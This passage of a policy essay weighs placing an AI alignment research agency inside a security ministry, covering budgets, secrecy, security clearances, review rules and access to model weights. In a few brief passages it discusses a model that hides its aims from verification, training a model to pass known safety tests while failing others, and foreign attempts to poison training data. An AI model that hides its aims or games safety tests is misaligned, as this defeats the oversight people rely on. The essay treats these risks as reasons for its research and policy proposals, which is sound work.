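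An agency inside a security ministry does not automatically get to use the ministry's computers. According to GovSignals, the first round of DARPA's AI Forge programme provides cloud computing and excludes the national laboratories. Unless a law or written agreement reserves computing time for the alignment agency, the theory team might wait behind weapons programmes.

Classified threat information would help the tool's designers more than the theory team. The cyber defence service may know how a foreign intelligence agency has tried to corrupt a model's training data, and the designers could add that attack to their tests. The theory team could use a few real examples of hidden behaviour to check its ideas, but it does not need to know who was responsible.

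The best argument for putting an alignment ARPA in a security ministry is that the ministry can use the results. Armed forces and security agencies will use advanced AI, and some of the most dangerous mistakes could happen there. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on a forum popular with alignment researchers, called DARPA's programme "a crucial step" towards getting alignment research into government and military systems. DARPA says industry neglects many security problems because they have no immediate commercial use. A ministry that buys AI models can also require suppliers to pass a test before it signs a contract, which a university or science agency cannot do.

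Military users can also adopt research from civilian agencies. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, gives the example of atomic physics research supported by the National Science Foundation and NIST. That research led to the atomic clock, which later made satellite navigation and precision-guided weapons possible. But this took a long time, and if AI keeps advancing quickly, an alignment agency may need users ready to try its results immediately.

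### Urgent work and working systems

The same users will also make urgent demands. A security ministry has to respond to attacks, leaks and broken equipment, and a research agency full of AI specialists is an obvious place to look for help. If the cyber defence service borrows ten people for a month after an attack, the theory team may lose its most useful colleagues just before a milestone. DARPA is better protected from these demands than most research agencies because the armed services have their own laboratories for urgent work.

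A ministry with more money does not necessarily fund more long-term research. The administration's request for fiscal 2027 would raise total funding for defence research, development and testing by 63 per cent but cut basic research by 11 per cent and applied research by 23 per cent.

| Type of defence research | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $2.40 billion | $2.14 billion |
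| Applied research | $7.94 billion | $6.09 billion |
| Advanced components and prototypes | $42.4 billion | $103.8 billion |
| Development of systems already in operation | $69.0 billion | $132.8 billion |
| All research, development and testing | $210.4 billion | $343.7 billion |

The money is going mainly to weapons and equipment that the department expects to use. The request shows that long-range work can shrink even in a ministry that is growing very fast, though it covers only one year, and $2.14 billion for basic research is still more than ten times the alignment agency's whole budget. The theory would have to compete with prototypes for attention, which would be less of a problem for the tool because it could pass for a prototype.

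### What secrecy does to research

Secrecy is more dangerous for a theory of verification than for a tool such as a chemical sensor. If a sensor is bad, someone will probably notice when it misses a chemical. A mistaken theory of verification might give the right result for every model until it was applied to one that had learned to hide its aims, and by then people would be relying on it. Researchers outside the ministry would have to look for the mistake before that happened, which they cannot do unless they are allowed to read the theory.

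*Security Classification of Information*, Quist's guide for people who classify documents at the Energy Department and its contractors, collects complaints from several decades of secret science. Only a few people can review classified work, and perhaps none of them has the right expertise. Rules that limit each person to the secrets they need for their own job stop colleagues in the same laboratory from comparing results. Teams follow dead ends that an outsider might have recognised, and standards may slip when researchers no longer face criticism from the best people in their field.

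Quist's evidence comes largely from committees and senior scientists, who had strong views about secrecy but seldom measured its effects. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) measures some of those effects using American patents from the Second World War. The patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 applications secret and lifted nearly all the orders at the end of 1945, so Gross could compare inventions that stayed secret for a long time with those that became public sooner.

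Later inventors were less likely to build on patents that had been secret for longer. The difference appeared mainly in patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded, so the secrecy orders seem to have delayed follow-on work without making people forget the inventions permanently. Firms that received many secrecy orders also shifted their patenting into other fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960.

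The comparison with an alignment agency is imperfect. The patent office imposed secrecy on private firms that had expected to sell their inventions, whereas a government researcher knows the rules in advance and still gets paid. But a delay of three or four years would matter a lot to alignment research, because other teams would need the theory before they could use it to design better tests.

Secrecy also achieved its purpose. Gross searched later patents and books for technical words that had first appeared in the titles of the secret patents, and found that use of these words jumped only after the government lifted the orders. This supports keeping some of the tool secret. If developers know exactly which emergencies a test contains, they can train a model that handles those but still fails at others, and an attacker can look for situations the test leaves out.

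The theory would be much harder to keep secret for long. Quist points out that in 1939 three groups in three countries independently measured the number of neutrons released by uranium fission within a few weeks of each other. If an alignment theory is ready to be discovered, a company or foreign university may find it anyway, and the ministry will have gained a few months but gone without outside checking.

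In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended a similar division. It thought secrecy was most useful close to design and production, and much less useful in research. It suggested that the Pentagon could perhaps classify 90 per cent less scientific and technical information. For the alignment agency, this would mean publishing the theory and keeping the tool's test cases secret.

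### Who can work there

Most of the people the agency needs work outside government. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), an Institute for Law & AI study of how to bring outside experts into government during an emergency, says that the great majority of American AI security specialists work in companies, universities and independent research organisations. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security. The institute found that the government's hiring and clearance procedures were too slow to bring in these specialists during a crisis.

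ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, reported in 2026 that defence contractors' employees waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance. Investigators took 97 of those days, and officials took another 126 to decide whether to grant the clearance. GAO found that average waits for these clearances grew steadily from fiscal 2022 to 2025.

A researcher who had to wait 243 days to start would miss two-thirds of the one-year tool project. A programme manager on a three-year term would lose more than a fifth of it. The five-year theory project could tolerate the delay more easily, but it also needs less secret information, so most of its team should not need clearances.

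Clearances also normally require citizenship, which excludes many of the best candidates. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. Some of these are American citizens who studied elsewhere and others have become citizens, so a citizenship rule would exclude a smaller share. A report quoted in the National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) found that half of the defence industry's scientists and engineers with advanced degrees were born abroad. The rule would mainly exclude recent arrivals, including many of the doctoral students who do much of the work in university laboratories.

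Some researchers will also stay away by choice. Quist quotes the Atomic Energy Commission, which complained in 1949 that scientists avoided its projects because they feared being unable to publish. In 1970, a Defense Department report found that laboratories doing highly classified work were having "more and more difficulty" recruiting the best people. AI researchers today can also take well-paid jobs at companies, although companies also keep many secrets.

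### Where HSARPA is a poor guide

HSARPA could deliver a scanner to the airport security service and see whether the service used it. The most important users of an alignment theory would be the few companies that train advanced models. The ministry could adopt the theory for its own systems and still have little effect on the models everyone else uses. A component's vote is therefore an even worse measure of the theory's value than it was for most of HSARPA's research. DARPA recognises that users outside government matter too, and its AI Forge programme aims to speed up adoption by industry as well as by federal agencies.

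The agency would also depend on these companies for access to the models it studies. HSARPA could buy explosives and build a test baggage hall, but an alignment team can't simply buy the weights of an advanced model. IAPS wants to arrange emergency access by building on CAISI's voluntary agreements with companies. A company might trust a security ministry more because the ministry can protect the weights, or less because it might use them to build weapons.

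Moving the agency to a civilian ministry would not remove all the secrecy, because companies would still want to protect their trade secrets. IAPS recommends exempting the enlarged testing office from freedom of information requests for sensitive commercial material. Even without classification, then, the theory team could find a weakness in a company's model and be unable to publish it.

The need may also be more urgent than in most long-range research. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that some experts expect AGI before the end of the decade. Suppose a theory finished in five years has an even chance of arriving in time to be useful. If the project has an 80 per cent chance of passing each review, the chance that the theory is both finished and useful is about 20 per cent. If the chance of passing each review is 95 per cent, that rises to about 41 per cent. Neither figure includes the risk that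 the research itself fails.

These odds make the one-year tool more attractive and better justify the cyber defence service's impatience. The theory is still worth pursuing, because a tool can show that a model behaved well in several thousand simulated emergencies, but not that it will behave well in the next one. A successful theory might show whether it will, so a sensible agency would fund both and ask the theory team to publish useful partial results along the way. Waiting eight months for a clearance, or several years for publication, also does much more harm when the deadline is short.

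### What the law could require

The law could protect theoretical research from urgent requests by reserving at least half of the agency's money for projects of three years or more, without requiring them to have a user inside the ministry. It could also bar the ministry from moving other programmes into the agency, as the American law does for ARPA-E. Neither rule would stop a director from calling five one-year tool projects a five-year programme, but an annual public list of projects, with their start dates and purposes, would make this easier to spot.

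The review rules could let the components comment on projects but not score them, and require managers to judge each project against its own milestones. The law could also require a full review every two years instead of every year. The theory would then face two reviews before its last year, and even if its chance of passing each one were still 80 per cent, its chance of surviving would rise from 41 to 64 per cent. However, the agency would fund some dead ends for an extra year, and managers could protect a favourite project by setting milestones it could not fail.

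A separate multi-year appropriation would stop the ministry from quietly spending the agency's money elsewhere. The agency could also set aside all $30 million for the theory at the start and release it as the team met its milestones, so that a later cut would fall mainly on new projects. But no legislature can stop a later one from taking the money back. A separate appropriation does not prevent late budgets either. In 2026 Congress passed its stopgap law a month before the fiscal year began, according to *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026).

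A change of minister is harder to guard against. The law could give the director a fixed term and make the government explain any dismissal to the legislature, but a determined minister could accept the embarrassment or wait for the term to end. A new director chosen for agreeing with the minister would inherit all the legal powers meant to protect the agency.

The law could make the agency's research public unless a named official classified a specific result for a fixed period. This would build on existing American policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (2006), the government restricts the results of fundamental research by classifying them. The agency could publish the tool's general design for other researchers to criticise and keep the test cases closed.

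Requiring officials to write down their reasons for secrecy would probably not be enough to prevent unnecessary secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* argues that an official can find a rationale for almost any decision, and recommends review by a wider group with independent views. The alignment agency could use a panel that included university researchers with clearances. The panel could overrule unnecessary decisions to keep work secret, but it could not review papers that cautious researchers had decided not to write.

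The law could limit clearances to the few posts that need them and let foreign researchers work on anything the agency intends to publish. This would open most of the theory project to the people best able to do it. Foreign researchers would still need visas, and the arrangement could also leave a cleared colleague knowing that the theory had failed on a secret military model but unable to tell the team. The agency would need a way to pass on the technical lesson without naming the model.

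The tool could also cause trouble by finding a serious fault in a model the ministry already uses. For a government project to build AGI, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal channel for technical staff to raise safety concerns, with a representative to keep them anonymous and a duty to resolve the dispute. An alignment agency could use the same procedure, and the law could require its director to report unresolved cases to a legislative committee. The committee could question the minister in private, but it could not force the ministry to stop using the model without another law. The public might never hear about the fault.

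The government could get some access to advanced models through its own purchases. Before buying a model, the ministry could require the supplier to let the agency's researchers examine the model's weights on a protected computer and publish findings that did not reveal trade secrets. Suppliers would probably accept this condition for a large contract but resist it for a small one. It would not apply to companies that chose not to sell to the government, so the theory team might still have to do much of its work on models that anyone can download.
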